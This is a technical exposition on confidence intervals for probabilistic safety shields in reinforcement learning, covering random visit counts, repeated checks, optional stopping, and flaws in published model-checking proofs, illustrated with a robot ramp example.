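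The designer can restore independence by keeping only the first visit to each pair in each episode. Karabag and Topcu mention a first-sample estimator as unbiased but imprecise, because it discards so much data. With hundreds of episodes, the loss may be acceptable, especially for states near the start that the agent passes through once or twice. The method doesn't suit the waterfall benchmark, whose log is one continuous run, or an agent that learns between episodes. If a fall in one episode makes the agent avoid the ramp in the next, the number of first visits also depends on the outcomes.

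### A martingale bound over all steps

Some probability bounds for dependent data need no such restrictions. If the robot takes the ramp at step t, let Dₜ = Xₜ − p, where Xₜ is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. If it does something else, let Dₜ = 0. The robot chooses its action before the outcome occurs, so the expected value of Dₜ given the past is always 0. This makes the Dₜ a martingale difference sequence and their running total a martingale. After all T steps in the log, the total is K − pN, where K is the number of falls.

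The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can stray from 0. Whatever the past, the possible values of Dₜ span a range of at most 1, and a lemma of Hoeffding's then gives

E[exp(λDₜ) | past] ≤ exp(λ²/8)

for any number λ > 0. Multiplying these bounds together over all T steps gives E[exp(λ(K − pN))] ≤ exp(λ²T/8). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, so

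P(K − pN ≥ a) ≤ exp(λ²T/8 − λa).

The best choice, λ = 4a/T, turns the right-hand side into exp(−2a²/T). Applying the same argument to the other direction and splitting δ between the two, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( T ln(2/δ) / 2 ) / N.

This is valid for any policy but often useless. With T = 10,000 steps, N = 100 ramp trips and δ = 0.1, the radius is 122.4/100 ≈ 1.22, larger than the whole range of possible probabilities. The calculation allows for random variation at all 10,000 steps, although 9,900 of them contributed 0.

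Strehl and Littman use a cruder version of this inequality, which would double the radius, but for a different purpose. They compare the rewards an agent collects with the rewards it could expect, and every step contributes to that comparison.

### A union over all possible counts

For the transition probabilities, Strehl and Littman rely on the list argument instead. They analyse an agent that explores by acting on the most favourable MDP inside its confidence regions, so its sampling depends heavily on past outcomes. The agent uses only the first m visits to each pair, so each pair has at most m possible intervals, one for each count from 1 to m. Strehl and Littman divide the error budget among all of these intervals and apply the union bound, which covers whichever interval the agent ends up using.

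The same repair works for a log. The ramp's visit count can't exceed the number of steps, so it has at most T possible values. Giving each an error budget of δ/T leads to the radius

√( ln(2T/δ) / (2N) ).

With the same numbers as before, the radius is 0.247, compared with 0.122 for a count fixed in advance. Reducing it to 0.122 takes about four times as many visits.

Karabag and Topcu avoid the dependence on T by giving larger counts smaller shares of δ. A count of n gets 3δ/(5n²), and the shares sum to less than δ even over infinitely many counts. Applied to Hoeffding's interval for one transition, this gives a radius of 0.252 at 100 visits, however long the log is. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) includes a proof that sums the error only over counts between a lower and an upper limit. If the designer can show that the count falls outside the range 50 to 150 with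 probability at most δ/2, the remaining δ/2 can be divided among the counts in that range, which gives a radius of 0.204 at 100 visits.

Allowing for random visit counts widens the intervals by a smaller proportion in a larger model, because the union bound over transitions has already widened them. With 1,000 transitions and δ = 0.1, allowing for 10,000 possible counts increases the radius at 100 visits from 0.223 to 0.309, or by 39%. Galesloot and colleagues could close the gap in their corollary, with about this much widening, by replacing δ_T with δ_T/T in their formula and centring the intervals on the observed frequencies.

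An agent that explores for reward can do well with such methods even when the intervals have no coverage and the guarantee no longer holds. In their experiments, Strehl and Littman removed the limit m and tuned the interval widths for reward. On one of the two test problems, the best setting gave the transition intervals a width of zero. A shield built from zero-width intervals would be the point-estimate shield again. The approach is still used for exploration, and *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds a new algorithm on it.

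### Bounds that grow with visits

The Azuma–Hoeffding calculation also has a direct repair. On a step without a ramp trip, Dₜ is 0, so exp(λDₜ) is exactly 1 and needs no allowance. If we count the allowance of λ²/8 only on actual visits, the product becomes

E[exp(λ(K − pN) − λ²N/8)] ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality now gives a radius of

ln(2/δ) / (λN) + λ/8,

which does not involve T. The designer has to choose λ before seeing the data, and the best choice for an expected count n₀ is λ = √(8 ln(2/δ)/n₀). If the log turns out to contain exactly n₀ visits, the radius equals Hoeffding's.

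The table shows the radius for δ = 0.1 when the designer planned for 100 visits in a log of 10,000 steps.

| Actual visits | Count fixed in advance | λ chosen for 100 visits | Union over 10,000 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.673 | 0.781 |
| 50 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.247 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.175 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.078 |

A guess that is wrong by a factor of two widens the interval by only 6%, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten still gives a narrower interval than the union over counts. But the radius cannot fall below λ/8, here about 0.061, so the union gives a narrower interval for a pair with many thousands of visits.

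Freedman's inequality takes this one step further by using the variance of each visit, p(1 − p), in place of the worst case of 1/4. In a common form it states that

P(K − pN ≥ a and Np(1 − p) ≤ v) ≤ exp( −a² / (2v + 2a/3) ).

Suppose the true risk is 0.05 and the logs contain up to 100 visits, so v = 4.75. Setting the right-hand side to δ/2 = 0.05 gives a of about 6.4. At 100 visits the observed frequency then exceeds p by less than 0.064, about half of Hoeffding's radius. For the rare failures that matter to a shield, this reduction can be larger than the widening needed to allow for a random count. Since p is unknown, the interval must include every value of p that the inequality does not rule out.

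### Setting a limit on the visits used

The list argument gives a simpler repair. The designer chooses a number c before looking at the log, then computes each interval from the first c visits to the pair. If the log has fewer than c visits, the interval is [0, 1]. The interval misses p only if at least c visits occur and the first c are misleading, which has probability at most δ. This method needs no union bound over counts and works with any fixed-sample formula, including Clopper–Pearson.

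Suppose the first 100 ramp trips in the log include 5 falls, and take δ = 0.1 for this transition alone. With c = 100, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.102, the same as in a planned experiment, so a shield with θ = 0.15 opens the ramp. If the log has exactly 100 trips and the designer instead uses a union over 10,000 possible counts, the upper end is 0.21 for Clopper–Pearson and 0.30 for Hoeffding. Both exceed θ, so a shield using either interval keeps the ramp closed.

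The limit leaves some data unused. Karabag and Topcu call a fixed number of samples per pair wasteful, because the learner ignores the extra visits to common pairs and learns nothing about rare ones. With Hoeffding's formula, one transition and a log of 10,000 steps, the limit still gives a narrower interval than the union bound if it keeps more than about a quarter of the visits. The designer can set different limits for different pairs, or use several limits, each double the last, and divide the error budget among them. But choosing a limit to match the counts in the same log would bring back the original problem, so the counts have to be estimated from a separate pilot log.

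These repairs also differ in what they assume about when logging stops. Keeping only first visits requires the number of episodes to be fixed in advance. A limit of c visits and a union over every count the log could have reached both remain valid even if the operator looks at the results to decide when to stop. The bound with a prechosen λ also remains valid in that case, by Ville's inequality, an extension of Markov's inequality.

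## Sampling until the bounds are tight enough

A designer who can always collect more data has to decide when to stop. Fixing the number of samples in advance is safe but can waste samples. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei, 2017) compares methods for estimating an unknown probability to within 0.05, each tuned to at least 95% coverage. For some values of the probability, the fixed-size method needed almost eight times as many samples as the paper's own method, which uses the results so far to decide when to stop. Many methods for analysing MDPs with unknown probabilities also use the data to decide when to stop, but they rely on fixed-sample intervals, which do not account for data-dependent stopping.

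### The loop

Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to estimate how likely a system is to meet a specification. For an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, the usual method repeats three steps:

1. Sample the MDP and count how often each transition occurs.
2. Infer a confidence interval for every transition probability from all the counts so far.
3. Solve the resulting interval MDP for a lower bound a and an upper bound b on the greatest achievable probability of meeting the specification.

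If b − a is below a chosen precision ε, the loop stops and reports the bounds. Otherwise it samples more. The claimed guarantee is that the final bounds enclose the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

A shield designer who keeps adding runs until the shield allows enough actions is running the same loop with a different stopping test. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop close to this one. That loop computes a policy for the worst case inside the intervals, compares the policy's guaranteed performance with a threshold, and keeps sampling while the result is "unsatisfactory".

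In both versions, the number of runs τ is a stopping time, which means that the decision to stop uses only the data seen so far. A fixed-sample guarantee does not cover the final interval I_τ, because τ depends on the outcomes, as the random visit counts in a log do. That dependence is a side effect of the policy in a log. It can reduce coverage more here, because the designer looks at the interval itself and stops when it is favourable.

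### Checking the ramp after every run

Suppose the ramp's true risk is 0.16, so a shield with θ = 0.15 should keep it closed. The designer computes a Clopper–Pearson interval with δ = 0.1 after every run and opens the ramp as soon as the upper end is below 0.15. That happens if the robot has no falls in the first 19 runs, or at most one in the first 30, or at most two in the first 40, and so on. If the ramp is still closed after 100 runs, the designer gives up.

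| Runs | Chance that a single check at this point opens the ramp | Chance that the ramp has opened by now, with a check after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| 76 | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 10.4% |

Whenever the ramp opens, the whole interval lies below the true risk, so these are also the probabilities that an interval misses it. With a single check, the probability stays within the 5% allowed for errors in this direction. Checking after every run raises it, within 100 runs, above the full 10% allowed for both directions, even though each interval on its own has the coverage Clopper and Pearson guaranteed.

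### The law of the iterated logarithm

The chance of at least one miss keeps growing because checks that are far apart are almost independent. After 10,000 runs, the first 100 make up only 1% of the data, so the interval at 10,000 depends little on the one at 100 and has its own chance of missing p. If the interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, the chance of a miss at any one check does not shrink to zero as n grows, so a designer who keeps checking will eventually get an interval that misses p.

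The law of the iterated logarithm makes this precise. For independent trials with a success probability p strictly between 0 and 1, it states that, with probability 1,

lim sup |p̂ₙ − p| / √( 2p(1 − p) ln ln n / n ) = 1 as n → ∞.

The distance between the observed frequency p̂ₙ and p therefore repeatedly comes close to the square root in the denominator. That square root shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n because of the factor ln ln n.

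Kueffner and colleagues use the law to prove that ordinary intervals cannot be valid at all sample sizes at once. Suppose that Iₙ always contains p̂ₙ and that its width is at most C/√n, where C may depend on δ. If Iₙ also contains p, then p and p̂ₙ are at most C/√n apart. But according to the law, infinitely many values of n satisfy

|p̂ₙ − p| > ½ √( 2p(1 − p) ln ln n / n ).

Since ln ln n grows without limit, the right-hand side eventually exceeds C/√n, however large C is. So with probability 1, the interval misses p at infinitely many sample sizes. The Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals both meet the two conditions. For any fixed n, each contains p with probability at least 1 − δ, but the probability that it contains p for every n is zero.

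The law also explains the worst case for the ramp. If the ramp's true risk is just above 0.15 and the designer never stops sampling, the ramp will almost certainly open eventually.

The proof does not tell us how soon a miss will come, and for Hoeffding's interval the wait can be extremely long. The distance in the law becomes larger than Hoeffding's radius only when

ln n > (2/δ)^(1/(4p(1 − p))).

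With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this takes about 485 million runs. With p = 0.05, the number of runs has about three million digits. A miss can happen much earlier by chance, but the theorem's certainty has no practical meaning for rare events.

### One guarantee for every way of stopping

A designer who doesn't want to commit to a stopping rule needs intervals that are valid under all of them. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this is the same as being valid at all sample sizes at once. In other words, the following two statements are equivalent:

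- For every stopping time τ, P(p ∈ I_τ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- P(for all n: p ∈ Iₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.

One direction is immediate. If every interval in the series contains p, then so does the one at which the designer stops.

For the other direction, suppose we stop at the first interval that misses p, or after N runs if none has missed by then. This is a stopping time because it depends only on the data so far and the fixed number p. By assumption, the interval at that time misses p with probability at most δ. It misses p exactly when some interval in the first N runs does, so the probability of any miss in those runs is also at most δ. Since this holds for every N, letting N grow gives the second statement.

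The opponent's rule requires knowing p, so no real designer could use it. The theorem implies that a fixed-sample guarantee is not enough to rule out too many errors, but not that a particular rule, such as stopping when b − a < ε, causes them. To show that the loop itself can fail, we need an example in which its own test stops it when the interval misses p.

### A loop that stops only when it is wrong

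Kueffner and colleagues give such an example, although the printed version mixes up the indices of its two steps. In a consistent version, a robot has to get through a door and then down a corridor. It gets through the door with unknown probability p and otherwise fails. The corridor always leads to the goal, so the true probability of reaching the goal is p, but the loop isn't given the corridor's success probability.

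Each of the two steps gets an interval with error budget δ/2. Suppose the sampler restarts the robot every time it has tried the door, so that it never collects data about the corridor. The corridor's interval stays at [0, 1], while the door's interval after n tries is [Lₙ, Uₙ]. Multiplying the two intervals gives the bounds on the probability of success:

a = Lₙ × 0 = 0 and b = Uₙ × 1 = Uₙ.

The loop stops when b − a = Uₙ is smaller than ε. Suppose ε = p. Then the loop stops exactly when its bounds [0, Uₙ] exclude the true value p. The law of the iterated logarithm holds for deviations below p as well as above it, so with probability 1 the loop eventually stops and returns wrong bounds, however small δ is.

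A method that is given the transition graph needs no interval for the corridor, because the corridor has only one exit. If the corridor instead fails with a tiny probability β, it does need an interval, and the true value becomes p(1 − β). With ε = p, the loop still stops with probability 1, and the probability that its bounds exclude the true value approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

This example is contrived for model checking, because the precision has to match an unknown probability and the sampler has to ignore half of the model. A sensible sampler would also collect data about the corridor, and the bounds could then become tight without any miss. But the example still refutes any proof that assumes only that each interval has fixed-sample coverage, because such a proof would have to work for this sampler and this ε too.

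With a shield, no such coincidence is necessary. Anyone who samples until a dangerous ramp opens will stop only when the interval is wrong, like the designer who retried until a shield could be built.

### The published proofs

In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues reported that most published versions of the loop use the full error budget δ again in every round. They name six works whose correctness proofs fail for this reason:

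- Weininger, Grover and colleagues (2021), *Guaranteed Trade-Offs in Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games*
- Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*
- Suilen and colleagues' 2022 work on anytime learning
- Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023), *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes under Limited Sampling Access*
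- Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*
- Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*

Two of the critics are correcting their own earlier work, since Weininger co-wrote the first paper on the list and Wienhöft the fourth. The critics exempt only one version of the loop, by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), which gives each round its own share of δ.

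According to Kueffner and colleagues, the faulty proofs rest on the idea that only the last round matters, because the loop discards the results of all the others. The proofs then apply the interval's guarantee to the last round as if someone had chosen it in advance. In effect, they assume that

P(error | the loop stops) = P(error).

But the loop stops because of what the intervals look like, and an interval can look good because it is wrong.

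This mistake is easy to make, and the paper by Suilen and colleagues contains an example. They state in a proposition that the true MDP lies within the learned intervals with probability at least 1 minus the error rate, and they justify this as a direct application of Hoeffding's inequality. That would be the right kind of argument for a single model built from planned sample sizes, but the loop builds a new model in every round at the same error rate. Only the variant with Hoeffding's intervals depends on the proposition, because the paper's main method uses Bayesian intervals.

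The same passage contains a separate error in its formula for covering all transitions at once. The formula divides the radius of each interval by the number of transitions, but the union bound requires dividing the error rate instead. For one state-action pair with two equally likely successors, this halves the radius, and at an error rate of 0.1 the interval then misses the true probability about 22% of the time in large samples. With 1,000 transitions, the intervals would be a thousandth of their proper width. The mistake may be only in the text, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will get intervals with almost no coverage, even in a single round.

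Statisticians had already encountered the problem with repeated checks. Chen and Chen (2013), in *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion*, point out that Franzén had earlier kept sampling until a fixed-sample interval shrank to the required length and assumed that it still had its original coverage. They call this a "fundamental flaw".

Some of the affected results still have a weaker guarantee. If the loop could never have run for more than R rounds, the union bound limits the probability of an error to Rδ. For example, with δ = 0.01 and at most five rounds, the bounds are correct with probability at least 0.95. R has to be a limit set beforehand, not the number of rounds the loop happened to need.

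### Why Hoeffding's bound hides the problem

A method can work even if its proof is wrong. Kueffner and colleagues looked for an implementation with Hoeffding's bound that reliably fails but couldn't find one. They attribute this to the bound being extremely conservative.

With a true risk of 0.16 and a check after every run, Clopper–Pearson has a 10.4% chance of wrongly opening the ramp within 100 runs. Hoeffding's interval has about a 0.003% chance, because it cannot open the ramp before run 67, and then only if the robot has never fallen. But it also delays opening safe ramps. If 5% of runs end in a fall, Clopper–Pearson can open the ramp after 40 runs with 2 falls, while Hoeffding's interval is still too wide after 140 runs with 7.

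Hoeffding's bound has another advantage when the goal is to estimate a single probability to a given precision. Its width depends only on n and δ, so the width test determines the sample size in advance. A half-width of 0.05 with δ = 0.1 requires 600 runs, whatever the outcomes. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) therefore counts this procedure as sound. The argument does not carry over to a whole MDP, where the gap b − a also depends on the observed frequencies and on which actions the sampler has tried. It also does not apply to a shield's test, which depends on the interval's position as well as its width.

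So it is unknown whether the published loops that use Hoeffding's bound meet their stated guarantees on realistic models. The search by Kueffner and colleagues is evidence that they usually do, but not a proof, and it doesn't cover narrower intervals used to save samples.

### Exact calculations for Clopper–Pearson

Budde and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of a procedure that computes the Clopper–Pearson interval after every sample and stops once its half-width is at most 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the coverage should be at least 0.9 for every p, but it is lower for some values because the width depends on the outcomes. A series with no falls reaches the target width after 29 runs, while an evenly mixed one takes about 290. Sampling therefore stops early when the observed proportion is misleadingly close to 0 or 1, before more data can correct it.

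Budde and colleagues surveyed tools that estimate a single overall probability from complete simulated runs. Of the ten that let the user set a precision, only two used a sound method by default, and both relied on the Hoeffding-type bound. UPPAAL SMC, one of the other eight, used the Clopper–Pearson procedure just described.

These calculations don't need simulation. Let M(n, k) be the probability that the final interval will miss p, given k falls in the first n runs. If the rule stops at that point, M(n, k) is 1 when the interval misses p and 0 when it contains it. If the rule continues, then

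M(n, k) = p · M(n + 1, k + 1) + (1 − p) · M(n + 1, k).

Working backwards from the largest possible n gives M(0, 0), the overall probability of a miss. Yaacoub and colleagues prove a recursion of this form for any rule that depends only on n and k and has a maximum sample size.

Frey's 2010 paper on fixed-width sequential intervals for a proportion used exact calculations of this kind. Kueffner and colleagues cite it as already showing that Clopper–Pearson with a width-based stopping rule is unsound for certain parameters. They regard this as a counterexample to the published proofs, which assume only fixed-sample coverage of the interval.

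Frey's paper also remedies this by using a smaller error level at every check, chosen so that the whole procedure has the required coverage. Yaacoub and colleagues reproduce the levels for a different interval, based on the normal approximation. The table shows these levels for an overall error of 5% and the resulting increase in the number of runs.

| Target half-width | Error level at each check | Extra runs |
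|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.56% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 4.33% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 4.87% | 1% |

Part of this adjustment makes up for the normal approximation rather than the repeated checks. Stopping on width does little harm, and the harm shrinks as the target gets narrower. This fits *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024), which shows that stopping a series of fixed-sample intervals at a target width is valid in the limit as the target goes to zero. In that limit, the necessary sample size becomes almost predictable, so the outcomes have little influence on it. Budde and colleagues stress, though, that coverage can still be too low at any particular width.

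This is less reassuring for a shield designer than for someone who only wants a precise estimate. A rule that stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough treats overestimates and underestimates of p much the same, especially when p is near one half. A rule that continues sampling until the ramp opens stops only on results that make the ramp look safe, so its errors all go in the dangerous direction. Choosing a narrower target width does not help, because this second rule has no target width.

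The exact method is also hard to extend beyond a single probability. Choosing the right error level requires knowing the coverage at every possible p. Chen and Chen warn that checking a grid of values is not rigorous, because coverage jumps as p changes. Instead, they bound the error over whole ranges of p and split any range where the bound is inconclusive. Budde and colleagues report that calculating Frey's adjusted level is already very hard at sample sizes of 100 to 1,000. In an MDP, the loop might stop at any combination of counts for all the state-action pairs, which makes the calculation infeasible for all but the smallest models.

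For a single probability, Budde and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of calculating the number of runs in advance. The Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half the runs end each way, so the designer can choose a number that is enough even in that case. For a half-width of 0.05 and δ = 0.1, 290 runs are enough, less than half the number that Hoeffding's bound requires. If p may be far from one half, the designer can first use part of δ for a rough interval and then calculate the sample size for the value inside it closest to one half.

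## A shield recomputed every thousand episodes

A loop that samples until its bounds are tight uses only its final intervals. In the method of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent acts under each successive shield, so a wrong interval can do harm even if a later update corrects it.

Brorholt and colleagues designed their method, adaptive probabilistic shielding, for applications without a simulator, where the agent has to gather its data in the real environment. They want few violations during training as well as a safe and rewarding final policy. They point out that these aims conflict, because an agent that avoids every uncertain action never learns which ones are safe.

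### How the loop works

In the standard set-up, training lasts 10,000 episodes and the shield changes every 1,000. The algorithm has three parts:

1. Before episodes 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, it estimates the transition probabilities from all the transitions recorded so far and computes a new shield.
2. At each step, with probability 0.95, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest estimated reward. Otherwise it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks.
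3. The algorithm records the next state and updates the reward estimates.

The shield limits the agent's actions, those actions determine which transitions the agent observes, and those transitions determine the next shield. In a log from a fixed baseline policy, the visit count for the ramp depends on where earlier trips ended. With the recomputed shield, it also depends on the ramp's estimated risk, because the shield closes the ramp if that estimate is too high.

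The first shield has no data, so its Hoeffding intervals run from almost 0 to 1, which makes them certain to contain the true probabilities but provides little protection. In most states every action looks unsafe, so the shield falls back on allowing any action within 0.01 of the safest. Since nearly all actions look equally bad, it blocks few. The second shield is usually very different, and in three of the five test environments the agent's reward dropped after the first update, then recovered as the agent adapted to the new restrictions.

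### Counting the error

In the version with Hoeffding intervals, Brorholt and colleagues set δ = 0.1. They divide δ among the transitions, as the union bound requires, but use the full 0.1 again for each new model. They evaluate the method by experiment and do not prove a guarantee for the whole training run.

A standard run has ten shields, nine of which use data. If each of the nine has a failure probability of at most 0.1, the union bound on the probability that at least one fails is 0.9. With an update every 250 episodes, 39 shields use data and the bound is 3.9, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Both bounds are justified only if each set of intervals has its stated coverage despite the random visit counts.

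Someone who needs only the final shield can ignore the earlier ones. The last update comes at episode 9,000 regardless of the data, so the final shield's failure probability is 0.1, again leaving aside the random counts. The sum of the shields' failure probabilities matters for safety during training, when the agent uses all the shields. It also matters if the designer stops at the first shield that seems good enough.

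### How much repeated checks raise the error

When failures coincide, the union bound overstates the probability of at least one failure. Failures often coincide here because successive shields share most of their data. The shield at episode 9,000 uses all the data behind the one at episode 8,000, plus one eighth more.

Medical statisticians studied the same problem in clinical trials, where investigators often test the results several times while patients are still joining. Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed results while the trial was running, and that most had no agreed rule for stopping. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated the effect of this repeated testing. Their calculations apply directly to confidence intervals, because a test at the 5% level rejects the true value exactly when the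 matching 95% interval misses it.

The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm when each test has a 5% error rate. The last column gives Pocock's figures, which are for normally distributed data and equally spaced tests.

| Number of tests | Union bound | If the tests were independent | Actual chance with accumulating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
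| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 100 | No limit | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | No limit | Almost 1 | 0.53 |

Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces Armitage and colleagues' result that testing binomial data after every one of 100 pairs gives a false alarm with probability 0.227, compared with 0.374 for normal data. The probability is lower partly because binomial results come in steps. Five identical outcomes in a row have a two-sided probability of 0.0625, so no test can reach the 5% level before the sixth pair.

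For a single estimate checked nine times with exact 90% intervals, the same calculation gives a chance of about 0.33 of at least one miss, far below the 0.9 obtained by adding the nine error probabilities. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, however, each interval has an error probability of only 0.0001, and at that level the data shared between checks reduces the total less. A small correction is usually enough to bring back an estimate that has barely crossed a distant limit, so misses at different checks coincide less often. Over nine checks, the chance of a miss for each transition is five to six times the chance at a single check, compared with about three times at the 10% level. The union bound over transitions then gives somewhat under 0.6 for the whole model.

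The looseness of Hoeffding's intervals makes a larger difference. At an error level of 0.0001, the radius is at least 4.45 standard deviations of the observed frequency. Hoeffding's bound is tightest for a transition with probability one half, and even then the interval for a well-visited pair has only about a 0.0000086 chance of missing the true value at a single check. Over 1,000 transitions and nine checks, these chances add up to 0.08, less than the 0.1 intended for one check. Over 39 checks, they add up to about 0.34. Rarer transitions have a much smaller chance of a miss.

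So nine updates probably reduce coverage only slightly in the Hoeffding version. But this calculation treats the visit counts as fixed, so it is not a proof. The result also depends on wide intervals. If the designer switched to Clopper–Pearson to let the shield allow more actions, most of this margin would disappear.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same practice in online experiments, where companies continuously monitor results with methods designed for a fixed sample size.

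### The risk in a single episode

To see what a failure of coverage costs, suppose that the shield limits the total risk of an episode to θ whenever its intervals contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield has this property if the intervals allow one to exist. Let Cₖ be the event that the intervals used in episode k contain the true probabilities, and let Vₖ be the event that the agent violates the specification in that episode. Then

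P(Vₖ) = P(Vₖ and Cₖ) + P(Vₖ and not Cₖ)

≤ θ · P(Cₖ) + P(not Cₖ)

≤ θ + P(not Cₖ).

The second line is valid because the shield changes only between episodes. By the start of episode k, the earlier data determine whether Cₖ holds. Those data do not affect the true transition probabilities, so for every past in which Cₖ holds, the soundness theorem limits the risk of the coming episode to θ. This limit applies even though the agent learned its policy from the same data, because the theorem covers every policy that obeys the shield.

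If the shield changed during an episode, a fall would be both a violation and a new observation that could move an interval onto or off the true value. Whether the final intervals were correct would then depend partly on whether the robot had fallen, so we could no longer assume, without further argument, that the risk given correct intervals was at most θ.

Adding the inequality over N episodes gives

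expected number of violations ≤ Nθ + Σ P(not Cₖ).

With N = 10,000, θ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the first term is 500. The first 1,000 episodes add nothing to the second term, since intervals that allow every probability cannot miss, and the other 9,000 add at most 0.1 each. The total is at most 1,400. (A shield that meets θ before there are any data would have to rely on actions whose safety follows from the transition graph alone.)

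With an update every 250 episodes, the same bound is 1,475. Updating four times as often hardly changes the bound because the sum depends on how likely the current intervals are to be wrong in a typical episode, not on the number of sets of intervals.

### One failure event for all the shields

The number of updates matters more when the designer wants assurance about a whole run. While the intervals are correct, each episode has a violation probability of at most θ given everything that came before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then limits how far the count can exceed its expected value. The chance that episodes with correct intervals produce at least Nθ + a violations is at most

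exp(−2a²/N).

For a = 152, this is just under 0.01. So if all the intervals are correct in every episode, the probability of 652 or more violations is at most 0.01.

If each of the nine shields has its own error budget of 0.1, the chance that all of them are correct could be as low as 0.1, and the designer can promise fewer than 652 violations with probability only 0.09. If a single budget of 0.1 instead covers the event that any interval is ever wrong, that probability rises to 0.89.

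The bound on the expected number of violations is the same in both cases. With separate budgets, however, most runs could in principle contain a failure, with the affected thousand episodes differing from run to run. A shared budget keeps every interval correct in at least 90% of runs, but each interval has to be wider.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also gives a guarantee that covers all episodes at once. If the designer already knows a strictly safe policy, the paper's algorithm can learn for K episodes without violating the constraint, with any chosen probability below 1. Its total loss of reward grows roughly as √K. The constraint limits a policy's expected cost, so individual episodes can still have high costs.

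### Risks that the shield does not count

Brorholt and colleagues' shield does not meet the condition in this derivation, even when its intervals are correct, because it does not account for past risk. Galesloot and colleagues' shield has the same problem. With θ = 0.05, Brorholt and colleagues' shield can allow an action with an immediate 5% risk at every step, as long as a completely safe continuation always exists. An agent that takes 20 such actions fails with probability 0.64.

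Replacing it with a shield that tracks past risk is difficult. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can both limit total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states, each with one harmless action and one fatal action. If the limit is 0.5, a policy may choose the fatal action in one state but not in both. When the agent is in one state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other.

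In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield, the agent supplies this missing information by choosing risk limits for the next states. Brorholt and colleagues note that other shields could replace theirs in the loop. With Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield, the per-episode bound would apply to the actions that the shield controls.

The bound would still not cover random exploration. The agent takes a random action on 5% of its steps, so a 100-step episode contains five on average. The shield neither blocks these actions nor reserves any risk for them. To extend the bound to the whole loop, we would have to add the probability that random exploration leads to a violation.

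The shield also checks only a limited number of steps ahead. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. When the shield checked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the final policy was always safe.

### Wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed actions

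When the agent collects its own data, a shield that blocks a safe action takes much longer to correct than one that allows a dangerous action.

Suppose the ramp has a true fall probability of 0.05 and θ = 0.15, so the shield should open it. The detour has a known outcome and always passes the test, so the first shield allows the detour and closes the ramp. If the robot reaches the junction once per episode, it then takes the ramp only when random exploration selects it over the detour, which happens in 2.5% of episodes. With an error level of 0.0001 for this transition, the upper end of the Hoeffding interval typically falls below 0.15 after about 500 trips, which would take about 20,000 episodes. After a standard run of 10,000 episodes, the robot has made about 250 trips, the upper end is still around 0.19, and the ramp remains closed.

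If the shield also restricted random exploration, the robot would never try the ramp. Brorholt and colleagues tested this variant and found that the agent generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments that route was good enough, but in two of the five the agent missed better ones.

Suppose the ramp's true fall probability is 0.25 and an unlucky early sample has led the shield to open it. If the ramp earns more reward, the robot uses it in nearly every episode. After a thousand episodes, the shield has enough data that the next update will almost certainly close the ramp, but by then the robot has fallen about 250 times. With updates every 250 episodes, it would fall about 62 times. More frequent updates give the shield more chances to make a mistake, but they shorten the time the agent is exposed to one.

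*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses this asymmetry in learning generally, where it is known as the hot stove effect. Learners sample options that look good more often than options that look bad, so they discover overestimates more often than underestimates. In Denrell's example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise one more. The average of all the payoffs drawn has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative for 58.7% of learners.

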